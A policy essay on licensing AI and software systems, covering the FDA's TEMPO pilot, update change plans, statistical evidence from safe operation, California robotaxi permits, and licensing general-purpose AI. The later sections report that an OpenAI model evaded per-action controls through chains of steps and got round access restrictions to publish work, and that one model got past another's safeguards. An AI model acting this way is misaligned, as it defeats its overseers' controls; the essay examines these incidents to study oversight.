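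The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses. Innolitics, a company that helps developers prepare FDA applications, therefore seems too generous when it infers from Limbic's selection that the FDA has found enough clinical evidence to put the device on the market.

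Critics also doubt that the pilot will produce useful evidence. *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device*, a Next Web article, describes Hogan Lovells' analysis and calls TEMPO a "side door" that may allow companies to promote and sell products in ways the device rules normally prohibit. The lawyers also observed that companies have been slow to use real-world data to support device applications, so the value of TEMPO's data is uncertain. The article adds that nobody has specified what will happen to a device, or its patients, if the data are inconclusive.

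That last gap matters most because the maker of a device that helps too little to show up in the data can always ask for another year, and by then some patients will rely on the device. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, warned companies that the leniency may be temporary, but the FDA has published no fixed end date for a participant that fails to establish a benefit. A simple fix, modelled on Japan's lapsing approvals, would be to end the exemption on a set date unless the maker has applied for authorisation with the promised results.

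TEMPO's central idea may spread. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026), the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, but it proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether it has the legal authority for its ideas. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the discussion paper drew hundreds of comments. One came from ATA Action, a telehealth trade group that wants change plans for these devices, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

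Since monitoring alone doesn't make the first months any safer, the FDA would still need limits on exposure like those in TEMPO.

### When small changes add up

Change plans are also harder to write for devices built on language models, because another company controls part of the product. AI companies regularly retire old models, so a maker such as Limbic must sometimes switch to a new one. Limbic tested four models and found that they performed similarly inside its software, although their quality varied when used alone. Innolitics suggests that such results could support a change plan covering future switches. These results would help, but a fifth model might fail in a way that none of the four did, and the study left out people at risk of harming themselves.

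In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) reports that the FDA also asks in its discussion paper about master files for these underlying models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers can refer to in their own applications. The agency could learn from it about a change that the device maker knows little about.

The broader objection to change plans is that many small updates, each acceptable alone, can produce a product that no regulator would have approved. How serious this problem is depends on whether each update is compared with the previous version or with the original. Suppose a diagnostic system detects 90% of cases, and its plan allows each version to detect up to one percentage point less than the previous one. After ten updates, it could detect 80%, doubling the number of missed cases. If every version must instead be within one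 point of the original, detection cannot fall below 89%.

A plan that compares each update only with the original system still lets the developer undo later improvements. If the system improves until it detects 95% of cases, an update that detects only 89% would pass. For people who had come to rely on the better version, the share of missed cases would more than double, from 5% to 11%. A stricter plan would compare each update with the best earlier version and allow a small margin for chance.

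Reusing the same test also makes it more likely that an inadequate update will eventually pass by luck. If a developer tries 20 updates that are all slightly too weak, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A long series of updates therefore needs fresh test cases, or a stricter pass mark as the number of attempts grows. If the developer kept a record of failed attempts, a regulator could see how many there had been.

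These precautions protect only what the plan measures. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak of respiratory disease changes who arrives at the hospital, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds constraints to treat age groups more fairly, and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers also modify it without the provider's oversight. The system's accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to doctors talking to patients' families. The provider insists it is the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a new assessment.

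Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements it must satisfy, and the degree to which it satisfies them. This test correctly identifies the new fairness constraints and explanations as changes that need a decision. But under a literal reading, any system that became more accurate would also count as new, so an improving system would need reassessment after every improvement the provider had not planned for. A minimum level for each requirement is more useful to regulators. A system could then change freely above the minimums, but would need review if it fell below one or if the requirements changed.

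Ferrario also points out that the AI Act has no test of its own for when two copies of a system count as the same. In the example, the provider has sold the system to twelve healthcare institutions. If each institution modifies its copy, a good safety record at one hospital is little evidence that the other eleven are safe, and pooling their data could hide a dangerous version. With 1,000 decisions at each hospital, eleven copies with an error rate of 1% and one with a rate of 6% would together produce about 170 errors, or 1.4%, which might look like a small general decline. Records of which version each hospital was using would reveal the faulty copy.

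In its guidance, the FDA partly answers the objection by asking manufacturers to assess the combined effect of all the changes in a plan. But they make that assessment before any of the changes exist, so it is itself a forecast. After a certain number of updates, a regulator could require the developer to repeat all the tests used for the original approval, including those for features that no update was supposed to affect. In Ferrario's example, testing whether doctors could still use the explanations would have revealed the problem while the accuracy figures looked normal.

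## Widening permission as evidence accumulates

A regulator can let a new system serve few people at first, and more as its record of safe use grows, instead of relying on a forecast that the system will improve. This reduces the number of people a dangerous system harms before anyone notices, and the early use of a safe system provides the evidence for letting it serve more people. The pace of expansion depends on how strong a period without harm is as evidence of safety.

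### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system causes harm at an unknown rate p per use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without harm is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n uses without harm, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

3/n

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives the 275 million miles that Kalra cited.

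This test is hard to pass for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths, on average, in 275 million miles.

| True safety of the car | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Twice as safe | 22% |
| Ten times as safe | 74% |
| A hundred times as safe | 97% |

After a death, the regulator could ask for more miles instead of rejecting the car. Reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles with one death, or 578 million with two. But each extra chance makes the test easier to pass by luck. A car no better than human drivers would pass at one of the three points (zero, one or two deaths) about 9% of the time, rather than 5%. The regulator should therefore decide how many chances to allow before the count begins.

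The calculation also assumes that each use succeeds or fails independently of the others. But failures often come in clusters, for instance when the first snow of winter causes every driverless car in a city to make errors on the same day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor who doubts independence, and who starts with too little confidence in the system, can end up less confident after a long clean run. The run may have been clean only because the system had not yet met the conditions in which it fails repeatedly.

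### Using what engineers know before release

The 3/n rule leaves out everything that engineers learned before the car's first mile. For example, a car may have a simple, separate monitor that brakes when an obstacle is too close, and engineers can check it much more thoroughly than a neural network. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can use this earlier evidence to state how likely each possible harm rate is, then update those probabilities as the car drives.

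Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. When a record contains few or no failures, arbitrary choices about those probabilities can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design target". Of all the sets of probabilities that fit the statement, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

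Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. If no deaths occur, the least favourable assumption is that the car either just meets its target or is just worse than human drivers. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence in the target, ε the target rate and p the human rate. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

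n = ln(19·(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as under the 3/n rule, and one who starts at 90% needs 69 million. An assessor who starts at 95% needs none, because they already have the required confidence.

The initial judgement can therefore matter more than the driving, and the developer usually supplies most of the evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the judgement on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. Some earlier systems turned out to have serious faults. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) notes that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of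 the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

With 90% initial confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. At Waymo's 2026 rate of 4 million miles a week, driving that far would take more than seven years instead of 17 weeks. The figure is so high because the method allows for the possibility that a car meeting its target would be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. If the assessor instead assumed that a good car was exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, the requirement would be about 500 million miles.

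### Accepting uncertainty in return for monitoring

A developer needs permission to run driverless cars before it can drive even 69 million driverless miles. Koopman and Wagner describe this as a circular problem, because only deployment can resolve the uncertainty that blocks deployment. They propose accepting less certainty at release in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards, an approach they call a positive trust balance. The developer must still do as much testing as is practicable, follow rigorous engineering standards and have a strong safety culture.

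They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a developer that collects data over 100 million miles of real driving, uses it to simulate 10 billion miles, and then tests its cars on the road for 10 million miles. Suppose there are 20 kinds of dangerous event that each occur once in 100 million miles. About seven of them will be missing from the collected data. One of those seven will occur about every 14 million miles, so a car that cannot handle them could be far more dangerous than human drivers even though it passed every test.

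Koopman and Wagner therefore want the developer to track near misses as well as crashes and to respond to every incident. Waiting for several fatal crashes before acting would be unacceptable. They also reject the argument that initial standards can be low because later updates will fix the faults. Their approach lets the regulator be less sure that the car is safe enough, but it doesn't lower the level of safety the regulator must expect. Improvement credit would lower that level.

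The proposal leaves open how much uncertainty is tolerable and how many cars a developer may run while that uncertainty remains. A strong safety culture is also hard for outsiders to verify, as officials learned when Cruise failed to tell them that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Limiting the public's exposure to the cars would protect people even if the regulator misjudged the company.

### Confidence bootstrapping

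Bootstrapping means using a small amount of safe operation to justify a larger amount, and then using that to justify more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* uses this idea to explain how aviation authorities can certify an aircraft after about a thousand test flights. Let P be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and q the chance of failure on each flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without failure is

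P + (1 − P)·(1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't depend on the number of flights, while the second shrinks as flights accumulate. But a clean record makes a large q less plausible, so the authority can trust the aircraft for somewhat longer each time.

Bishop and colleagues propose a rule for growing a fleet as evidence of safety accumulates. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the chance of an accident caused by the system stays acceptably low. If an assessor is initially 92% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, and wants a 95% chance of no such accident, the horizon is five times the amount of accident-free operation so far. With a fixed fleet, two months without an accident would justify ten more months of operation.

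Growing the fleet shortens the horizon. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years without an accident, which would justify ten more years with the same five vehicles. If the company instead adds ten vehicles every month, the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months, which gives the regulator more time to review the record before the next decision.

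With this method, a short operating record can justify only a limited amount of further operation. To justify 100 times as much operation as the system has completed, the assessor must start with almost as much confidence as they want to end up with. The researchers consider the method best suited to machines in controlled places such as mines and factories. For cars on public roads, it works only in the early period, because even a very safe fleet will eventually have an accident, and one accident removes all the confidence gained from the method.

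### A budget for harm at each stage

A regulator that can tolerate some risk of harm could give each stage a budget. Suppose a system has completed N uses without harm. The 3/N bound is the highest rate that the record plausibly allows. If the regulator permits at most B expected harms in the next stage, computed at that rate, the stage can contain

B·N/3 uses

With a budget of 3, each stage doubles total use. Starting from 1 million clean uses, the total passes 275 million in the ninth stage. With a budget of 1, each stage adds only a third to the total, so reaching 275 million takes 20 stages.

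These budgets are upper limits, and a regulator that pauses the system at the first harm would usually see far fewer harms. A system whose true rate is 1 harm per million uses has a 37% chance of getting through the first doubling without a harm, and only a 5% chance of getting through the first two. The budget matters more when harms take time to discover, because the whole stage may be over before anyone can stop it.

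Each stage also has to last long enough for slow harms to appear. The danger of Vioxx emerged only after 18 months of treatment. Nine stages of 18 months would take more than 13 years, but on a shorter schedule the system could expand to its full size before the first patients fell ill.

The cap should apply to use, not to the number of vehicles or customers, because a company limited to 500 cars could double the public's exposure by running each car for twice as many hours. The stages also have to include difficult conditions. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record to predict winter safety, and a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a fleet will later drive.

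Some engineers reject driverless trials of this kind altogether. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) argues that bootstrapping by miles and phased deployment "won't work the way you hope they will", and that testing for safety without a driver is itself unsafe. This is a strong objection to using the public to find out whether a car is basically competent. It is weaker if the developer has already shown basic competence in tests with trained drivers on board, and uses phased deployment to look for faults too rare to appear in those tests.

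### What survives an update

The greatest difficulty with this approach is that each update makes the evidence from earlier versions less relevant, even if the update makes the system safer. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance that the 3/n rule requires. Even if nobody had died during those miles, they would not prove that the current software was as safe as human drivers, because earlier versions drove much of that distance.

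Restarting the safety record after every update would discourage developers from correcting faults. But carrying the whole record forward would credit a dangerous update with the safe operation of earlier versions. Zhao and colleagues have a theorem for the cases in between. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the theorem gives the most cautious conclusion consistent with that confidence.

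Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for an assessor who started out 90% confident in its design.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With a 1% doubt, the new version needs about five weeks of driving at Waymo's current rate, and with a 20% doubt it needs about ten months. In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though it has the old record behind it. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old design, but has no such direct confidence in the new one, only a weaker belief that it is no worse than its predecessor.

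When the assessor has real doubts about an update, very strong evidence that the old version is safe can increase the number of miles the new version needs to drive. If the old version has driven an enormous distance without a death, it must be extremely safe, but the new version could be much worse than the old one and also worse than human drivers.

Small risks add up over many updates. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making the system worse, the chance that at least one of 20 updates did so is 18%. A developer that issues an update every two weeks would reach 20 updates within a year. It would also be on its third version before the first had driven the extra 19 million miles.

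Developers can reduce the doubt by testing each update against a large set of past failures, or by installing it in a few cars before the rest of the fleet. They can also leave a simple safety monitor unchanged while they retrain the rest of the software. Zhao and colleagues consider an unchanged monitor a possible reason to treat the fleet's overall risk as roughly constant, but caution that retraining changes the kinds of mistake the monitor has to catch.

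A regulator could reflect this in the stages. A system might stay at its current stage after a narrow correction, while a retrained driving model would drop back one or two stages and have to advance again. The pre-authorised change plan could specify how each type of update affects the system's stage, so that a developer would know the effect before making the update.

The same theorem applies when a developer moves an unchanged system to a new city, with the second city taking the place of the second version. An assessor who is 99% confident that Austin is no more dangerous for a car than Phoenix would want about 19 million clean miles there. That confidence would be hard to justify for Waymo, because its advantage over human drivers in the IIHS study differed so much between the two cities.

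### Robotaxi permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already grants permission in stages. Under the rules it adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the requirement for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

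The 50,000-mile requirement, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about two hours, proves very little about rare harm. Even if a car drives that far without incident, the 3/n rule shows only that its fatality rate is less than about 5,500 times the human rate. The requirement can expose a car that fails often, but the DMV must rely on the safety case and monitoring for everything else, much as Koopman and Wagner propose.

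The rules also opened the state to heavy autonomous trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

Monitoring has become stricter. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also report collisions, stranded vehicles and failures of the driving system, and the DMV can demand information about risky behaviour. The police notices are especially useful because they don't rely on the company to notice or disclose its own mistakes.

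The DMV can limit a company's fleet or routes, or suspend or revoke its permit, for repeated or serious violations (Particle.news, *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*). Local officials can also keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency (Rodriguez, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). From 2028, a separate state law will allow penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). A company with thousands of cars could easily afford such a fine, so limits on its fleet are the more serious threat.

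### The ban on Waymo's freeway driving

The DMV used its power to narrow Waymo's permit in November 2026. In May, Waymo cars had driven into active construction zones on freeways, and the company paused its freeway service. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed the service later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

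On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in the other states where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and describes the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

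The order returned freeway driving to the first stage of the permit system. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. A regulator can impose this partial withdrawal more easily than a complete ban, because most passengers keep the service. The DMV also did not let Waymo's good overall record excuse the fault. A large reduction in injury crashes across all driving is weak evidence about the danger to people repairing a freeway at night.

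The DMV acted on incidents that had hurt nobody, as Koopman and Wagner recommend. But new incursions by driverless cars showed that Waymo's corrections after May had not solved the problem. The DMV could have required proof that the corrections worked before the service resumed, as it does now.

That proof should count encounters with construction zones, since most freeway miles contain none. If cars wrongly entered one in 1,000 closed work zones, about 3,000 correct responses in a row would show that the rate had fallen below that level, and 30,000 would show a tenfold reduction. Specialists could supervise those encounters, and some could take place on test tracks. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates the probability of failure separately for each type of situation. A regulator could then widen permission for ordinary streets while keeping the cars off freeways.

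### Staged authorisation in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 could allow the same kind of gradual expansion through the conditions on an authorisation. These might limit a vehicle to a few streets and good weather at first, then allow other areas as evidence arrived. Every expansion would have to pass the full safety test, so a good record on quiet streets could support an application to use busy ones but would not guarantee approval.

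The scheme was still not in force in June 2026, so Britain has no record comparable to California's. It would be reasonable to set the evidence required for each expansion before the first company applies, while no passengers depend on the service.

### Expiry dates

If a licence expires, the developer has to show that the system still deserves permission, rather than the regulator having to prove that something is wrong before it can act. The main weakness, as Japan's time-limited approvals show, is that officials can extend the deadline.

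An AI licence could expire after a certain amount of use instead of a fixed period. A licence for 10 million uses would come up for review within a month if the system became popular, and after several years if it did not. The regulator would have about the same amount of evidence in either case. A time limit would still be necessary to catch harms that develop slowly and to review systems that hardly anyone uses.

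Expiry is also a more credible threat if it does not mean a complete shutdown. A robotaxi company that missed its deadline could return to the fleet size of the previous stage. Some passengers would wait longer for a ride, but the regulator would not have to choose between ending the service and ignoring the deadline.

### Financial bonds

A bond is money that the developer deposits and loses if it fails to meet a stated condition, so the developer bears some of the cost of an optimistic forecast. Suppose early permission is worth $50 million to a developer, and the regulator demands a $200 million bond that the developer forfeits if its harm rate is above the limit after two years. A developer that is 90% sure of success expects to lose $20 million of the bond, which is less than the permission is worth, and will go ahead. One that is only 60% sure expects to lose $80 million and will wait.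 The regulator can learn something about the developer's private forecast from this decision without making its own forecast.

But bonds have serious drawbacks. A large company can afford one more easily than a small company with a safer product. Luck also affects whether a developer loses its bond. If the limit allows 10 harms and a system's true rate would produce 8 on average, the count will still exceed 10 about 18% of the time. And a developer that stands to lose $200 million over one more reported harm has a strong reason not to report it, so the count must come from others, such as the police, hospitals or insurers.

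A bond also does not protect the first people exposed to the system. It is more useful for guaranteeing that a company will finish a required study or pay its victims than for justifying the release of a system that is not yet safe enough.

### Automatic stop rules

A stop rule states in advance how many harms will pause a system's expansion or suspend its use, so the regulator doesn't have to decide under pressure from the company and its customers. The number is hard to choose. Suppose a stage allows 2 million uses, and a good system causes 0.25 harms per million uses while a bad one causes 2.

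| The rule stops the system at | Chance of stopping the good system | Chance of missing the bad system |
|---|---|---|
| The first harm | 39% | 2% |
| The second harm | 9% | 9% |
| The third harm | 1% | 24% |

Stopping at the second harm treats the two errors about equally. If the harm is death, a regulator might prefer to stop at the first and accept that this will often delay a good system. The regulator could also freeze the size of the fleet after one harm, while investigators look into it, and take the cars off the road after a second.

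Even a rule that requires a stop after the first road death may trigger too late, because a dangerous fleet can drive tens of millions of miles before killing someone. The rule therefore also has to cover more frequent events, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed work zone. The regulator should define these events by what happens on the road, so that a developer cannot avoid a stop by attributing each one to a different software fault.

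## Whether general-purpose AI can be licensed this way

A robotaxi does one job, so a regulator can list most of the events that should take it off the road. A general-purpose AI model may draft a contract, discuss a user's chest pain and write software within an hour, and each use can go wrong differently. The developers of these models also make the boldest argument for early release, claiming that the world learns to make AI safe by using it.

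### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable systems and learns from each, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. OpenAI therefore treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, and at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. It now expects steady progress, in which working with each system prepares it for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

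OpenAI expects gradual release to improve safety by revealing how people misuse a model and how the model fails in real use, and by giving society time to adapt. Looking back on its first ten years, the company called this approach, known as iterative deployment, one of its best decisions and said it had become the industry standard.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) makes the newest version of the argument. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that no existing test had caught. Many of the company's controls checked one action at a time, but the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

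OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can halt the work. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

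This is good evidence that use reveals failures tests miss. But it supports staged permission better than general release, because the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company could stop the trial when it went wrong. The replays also provide little evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents.

The argument about adaptation is harder to test. OpenAI compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built protections such as seatbelts. But Americans had been buying cars for more than half a century before a 1968 federal requirement put seatbelts in new ones, while AI developers now replace their models every few months. If a hospital needs two years to adjust to a model and the developer replaces it every six months, the developer will have released four successors by the time the hospital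 is ready. Some of the adjustment will carry over, but OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

With general-purpose AI, the promised safety improvement often comes as a different, more capable model. People may give that model so many more tasks that total harm rises, even though it is safer per task.

OpenAI accepts that some models may be too dangerous for ordinary release. It says it might test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only their outputs. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A licence would put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to show that the model was safe enough.

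### Harms too large to learn from

Learning from failures in deployment requires that society can withstand them. When Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing the most capable models, they were concerned about harms so serious that remedies afterwards would not be enough. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, correcting the model afterwards would protect only against later ones.

The statistics of rare disasters make the problem worse. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a draft essay by a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, borrows a simple model from insurance. If N incidents occur in a period and Y1, Y2 and so on are their costs, the total harm is

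X = Y1 + Y2 + … + YN

From a short record, a regulator can estimate how often incidents happen but may learn almost nothing about how bad they can get. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $10,000 each and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The average cost is then about $1 million. After 100 incidents, there is a 90% chance that the regulator has seen only small ones, in which case it would estimate the average at $10,000, about a hundred times too low.

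Carpenter also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. This assumption is especially poor for AI, because a more capable model may be able to cause a kind of harm that its predecessors could not.

However, a regulator who applied this argument to every product that someone could imagine causing a catastrophe would approve nothing. Carpenter makes this point too, and wants exercises in imagining catastrophes to consider how people would respond to the danger as well as the danger itself. Regulators need some way to tell which harms they can learn from after release and which they cannot.

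### Four properties of a tolerable harm

Learning after release is tolerable only if the harm has four properties:

- It is frequent enough to measure, so that the record can distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one fairly soon.
- It is limited in size, so that society could absorb even the worst single incident.
- It is visible, so that somebody can recognise it and trace it to the system.
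- It is reversible, so that the developer can stop it quickly and most victims can recover.

Four harms from general-purpose models show how differently the test can turn out.

| Harm | Frequent enough to measure? | Limited in size? | Visible? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | Yes | Usually | Only if doctors check a sample | The advice is, but some injuries are not |
| Emotional dependence | Probably | For each person | Poorly | Slowly |
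| Aid to a biological attack | No | No | The attack is, but the aid may not be | No |
| An agent's unauthorised actions | Minor ones are | Only if its access is limited | If someone keeps and searches the logs | Sometimes |

Wrong medical advice comes closest to passing. Developers rarely learn what happened to the person who asked, but they can pay doctors to grade a random sample of answers. If the doctors find 50 dangerous answers among 10,000, and 25 among another 10,000 after a correction, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Grading measures the advice rather than what people did with it, but it is still far better than waiting for complaints. The main worry about the size of the harm is repetition, because a model that gets the dose of a common drug wrong may get it wrong for everyone who asks.

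Emotional dependence is much harder to detect, since dependent and satisfied users both come back every day. A developer could compare two versions of a model on randomly chosen groups of users, but it might replace both versions before a slow harm appeared. Stopping the harm is also slow, as OpenAI found when users resisted the retirement of GPT-4o.

Deployment would reveal little about whether a model helps people carry out biological attacks. Suppose a model doubles the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of a decade without an attack falls only from 99% to 98%, so such a decade would barely indicate whether the model had raised the risk. Even after an attack, investigators might not discover that the attacker had used AI.

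A regulator could instead measure something more common, such as how often people get round a model's safeguards. Carpenter suggests that such tests might work like the surrogate endpoints used for drugs. But improvement on this measure can be misleading. If a developer cuts the success rate of each attempt from 5% to 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Carpenter cites 2023 research in which one AI model got round another's safeguards, often in fewer than 20 tries. Drug regulators can eventually check whether shrinking tumours led to longer lives, but nobody can wait for enough attacks to check this surrogate.

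Developers can also run most of these tests before release by paying people to attack the model. Public use would expose the model to the inventiveness of real attackers, but the first successful attack might cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

Unauthorised actions by agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, are the most mixed case. Most of those Anthropic reported in October 2026 did little damage, and the logs recorded them. During OpenAI's internal trial, the model got round restrictions on outside access and published some of its work on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but others had already copied the method. The incident did no obvious harm, but the same behaviour could be disastrous in an agent that had access to confidential records or controlled industrial equipment.

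For agents, the four properties depend partly on the terms of release. A regulator can limit the harm from the worst possible incident by restricting what the agent can access, make incidents visible by requiring logs, and require a person to approve any action that cannot be undone. It has no comparable way to limit the harm from a biological attack once someone has the instructions.

Because one model can cause all four harms, a licence should set a separate release threshold for each. If it used one combined threshold, a model's excellent medical advice could offset the help it gave to an attacker.

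### How the licensing proposals treat improvement

Anderljung and colleagues propose assessing each model's risks before release and setting restrictions based on the results. A model that posed no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. One with severe risks but some safe uses could be released with safeguards, and one whose severe risks nobody could reliably control would not be released. Developers would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and tighten the safeguards if a model proved more dangerous than expected.

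They come closest to improvement credit with models for which the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Developers could release such a model under careful monitoring, and after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, it could join the "no severe risk" group. This rewards better knowledge of the model without assuming that the model becomes safer.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety on its own, because by the 3/n rule it shows with 95% confidence only that catastrophes happen less than three times a year on average. The monitoring provides more evidence because it also covers new techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities in a model, which may appear well before anyone uses them to cause harm.

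The paper also recommends that risk assessments consider possible defences, since a model is less dangerous in a better-protected society. A regulator could reasonably count a vaccine programme that already exists, but counting one that the government hopes to build would amount to improvement credit.

*Certified Safe* is stricter. It proposes a federal agency that would write requirements for each large model, and the developer would have to meet all of them before release. If the model failed one, the developer could change the model or ask to release it for a narrower purpose.

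The plan uses forecasts only to add precautions. Before training, the developer predicts what the model will be able to do at various stages, and the agency sets safety measures for those abilities with a margin for error. After approval, the developer can retrain the model to fix a safety problem if it tells the agency. The agency may then repeat some tests while people continue to use the model. This makes corrections easier without lowering the original requirements.

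*Safe before sale* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposes requiring approval before an AI model goes on the market, based on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. At first, the requirements would be lighter and more disclosure would be required. The regulator would learn from the early applications and then set fixed standards.

This plan relies on the regulator's own expertise improving. But the earliest models would pass under the weakest rules, and companies might then treat those models as the standard for later ones. As a partial answer, the institute proposes giving only a small group, such as vetted researchers, access to a model until the developer has shown that it is safe for wide use.

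Carpenter asks whether the FDA's methods could work for AI at all, and does not propose a licence. The FDA knows what the product is, which company is responsible for it and which injuries to count, but a regulator of AI may know none of these. Cheap techniques for adapting models could produce thousands of variants, and many of the worst harms have never happened. Carpenter still thinks governments could experiment with approval rules, starting with registration and incident reports. Rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules for drugs, because professions and industries have not yet grown up around the AI rules.

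None of these works would let a model that falls short today pass just because its developer expects to improve it. This is notable for the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose co-authors included Brundage and several people then working at OpenAI.

### The case for monitoring instead of approval

Many people think governments should not require approval at all. OpenAI has argued that AI at roughly today's level should face minimal extra regulation, although it treats superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a separate case. Carpenter notes that libertarian critics would rely on self-regulation, legal duties of care and lawsuits. Others favour safety management, in which the regulator examines how a company finds and controls risks rather than testing each product.

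These critics have good reasons. If no set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, passing the tests may give false confidence. Companies may also design products to pass the tests. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that premature rules could become outdated and that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies. Without harms to count, a regulator also has no obvious numerical threshold.

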